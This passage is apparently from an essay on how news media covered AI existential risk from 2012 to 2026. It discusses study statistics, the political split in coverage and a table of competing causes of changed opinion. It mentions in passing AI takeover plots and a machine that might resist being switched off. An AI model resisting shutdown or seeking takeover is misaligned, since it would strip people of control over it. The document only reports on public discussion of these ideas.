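| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential share is about 1,180 articles, less than 3 per cent of everything they gathered. When they checked the model's labels against their own, the labels were often wrong, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the gap between 7 and 51 is too large for ordinary labelling mistakes to explain.

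These figures are evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that coverage of extinction crowds present harms out of the news. Journalists wrote about jobs, deception and privacy far more often than about extinction. A critic could reply that a count of articles gives a front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton the same weight as a short item about a chatbot, and that ministers remember the interview. That may be true, but this study did not test claims about prominence.

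For *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) found 196 relevant articles in British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's release. Most mentioned existential risk only in passing. The five she analysed in detail tended to quote somebody influential about it and then change the subject. Readers learned little about how the disaster might happen.

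Reports of Musk's tweets in 2014 had the same fault. Horváthová said she opposed talk of distant catastrophe, and five articles is a very small sample. Supporters of the AI risk argument could still accept her finding, since they had been making the same complaint for years.

The five articles also made much the same comparisons as earlier coverage. The *Daily Mail* asked whether people were creating a monster that would enslave them, called killer robots a reality, and listed Musk, Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among its authorities. To its credit, it mentioned the paperclip machine. *The Guardian*'s article used *Star Trek* and *Terminator 2* to reject the danger as silly, a distraction, and a form of advertising for technology companies. Even a 2026 academic journal article by Bareis and colleagues opened by comparing hostile AI takeovers to the plots of science-fiction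 blockbusters.

The people quoted had changed much more. One of Horváthová's five articles was *The Independent*'s report of the Center for AI Safety's statement, which quoted Hinton, Hassabis, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In 2014 the same newspaper had named a physicist in its headline and mentioned the AI researcher only at the end. By 2023 a reporter could fill an article with quotes from people who had built the technology, so critics could no longer object that no real expert was worried.

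The coverage had also begun to split along political lines. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study that overlaps with the first, compared American outlets. When right-leaning outlets covered the safety of AI systems, they concentrated on dangerous abilities and extinction, while left-leaning outlets wrote about systems that were unreliable or easily misled. No similar political split stands out in the coverage of 2014, when the usual division was between famous people and the researchers who disagreed with them.

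Some organisations tried to improve reporting by training journalists. In 2025 these included FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. A reporter who understands why a machine might resist being switched off is less likely to invent a motive for it. But training from people with a stake in the argument can make reporters less critical, so readers should know who provided it. Polls in 2026 found high public concern about AI. By then many people had used AI themselves, so the polls don't show how much of that concern came from what they had read.

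### Testing the other explanations

Any of several other events in the same years as the coverage could have produced the same changes. The expected timing of the changes depends on which one caused them.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What fits | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | Changes soon after the bursts of November 2012 and 2014–15, with references to them | The White House on industry leaders; Crawford's article | Most leading sceptics in machine learning were unmoved |
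| Advances in AI | Changes after AlexNet, AlphaGo and ChatGPT | AlphaGo in the Commons report; the jump in coverage after ChatGPT | CSER's founders made their plans before AlexNet |
| Bostrom's book | Changes after July 2014, citing the book | Musk's tweet; "Concrete Problems" | MIRI's new name came earlier, and the change of 2023 much later |
| Donors' money | More research within a year or two of grants | New safety projects from 2015 | Grants don't explain what MPs or editors did |
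| Direct persuasion | Changes first among people whom advocates had met | The Puerto Rico letter; FHI's evidence to MPs | Some researchers heard the case in person and stayed indifferent |

Muehlhauser had told LessWrong about CSER in April 2012, so the centre can't have been a response to AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin that autumn and turned much of the field towards such networks. The CSER headlines appeared a few weeks after the contest, but the reporters who wrote about a Terminator centre didn't need a technical breakthrough, since the university had given them a press release.

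Cause and effect are hardest to separate in 2014 and 2015. Bostrom's book, the warnings from Musk and Hawking, FLI's conference and Musk's donation all came within about six months, so timing alone cannot distinguish between explanations. The events also reinforced each other. Musk read the book before he gave the money, newspapers covered the book partly because of Musk, and FLI could offer researchers grants as well as arguments.

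In July 2015 FLI divided about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy among 37 research projects. With this money, researchers who might have considered AI safety too odd to work on had a respectable way to pay a student to study it. Newspaper articles could not have provided that. They might have helped a donor hear of the subject, though Musk learned of it from a book and Holden Karnofsky from people who kept asking him to evaluate the Singularity Institute.

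The timing of AI coverage as a whole suggests that advances and products drove it more than celebrity warnings did. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Brantner and Saurwein, which found that about 40 per cent of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came in 2018, and one by Nguyen and Hekman, which found that reporting declined after that year. Musk and Hawking made their best-known warnings in 2014, four years before the peak.

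Yoshua Bengio and Hinton did not join the alarm in the headlines of 2014 and 2015, and Bengio told reporters then that superintelligence was very far off. Both spoke out in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Hinton said that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. Bengio also gave the unexpected ability of the new language models as his reason. The argument they now accepted was largely the one in Bostrom's book, published nine years earlier.

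After changing his mind about the danger of AI, Hinton resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about it, and explained his reasons in an interview with *The New York Times*.
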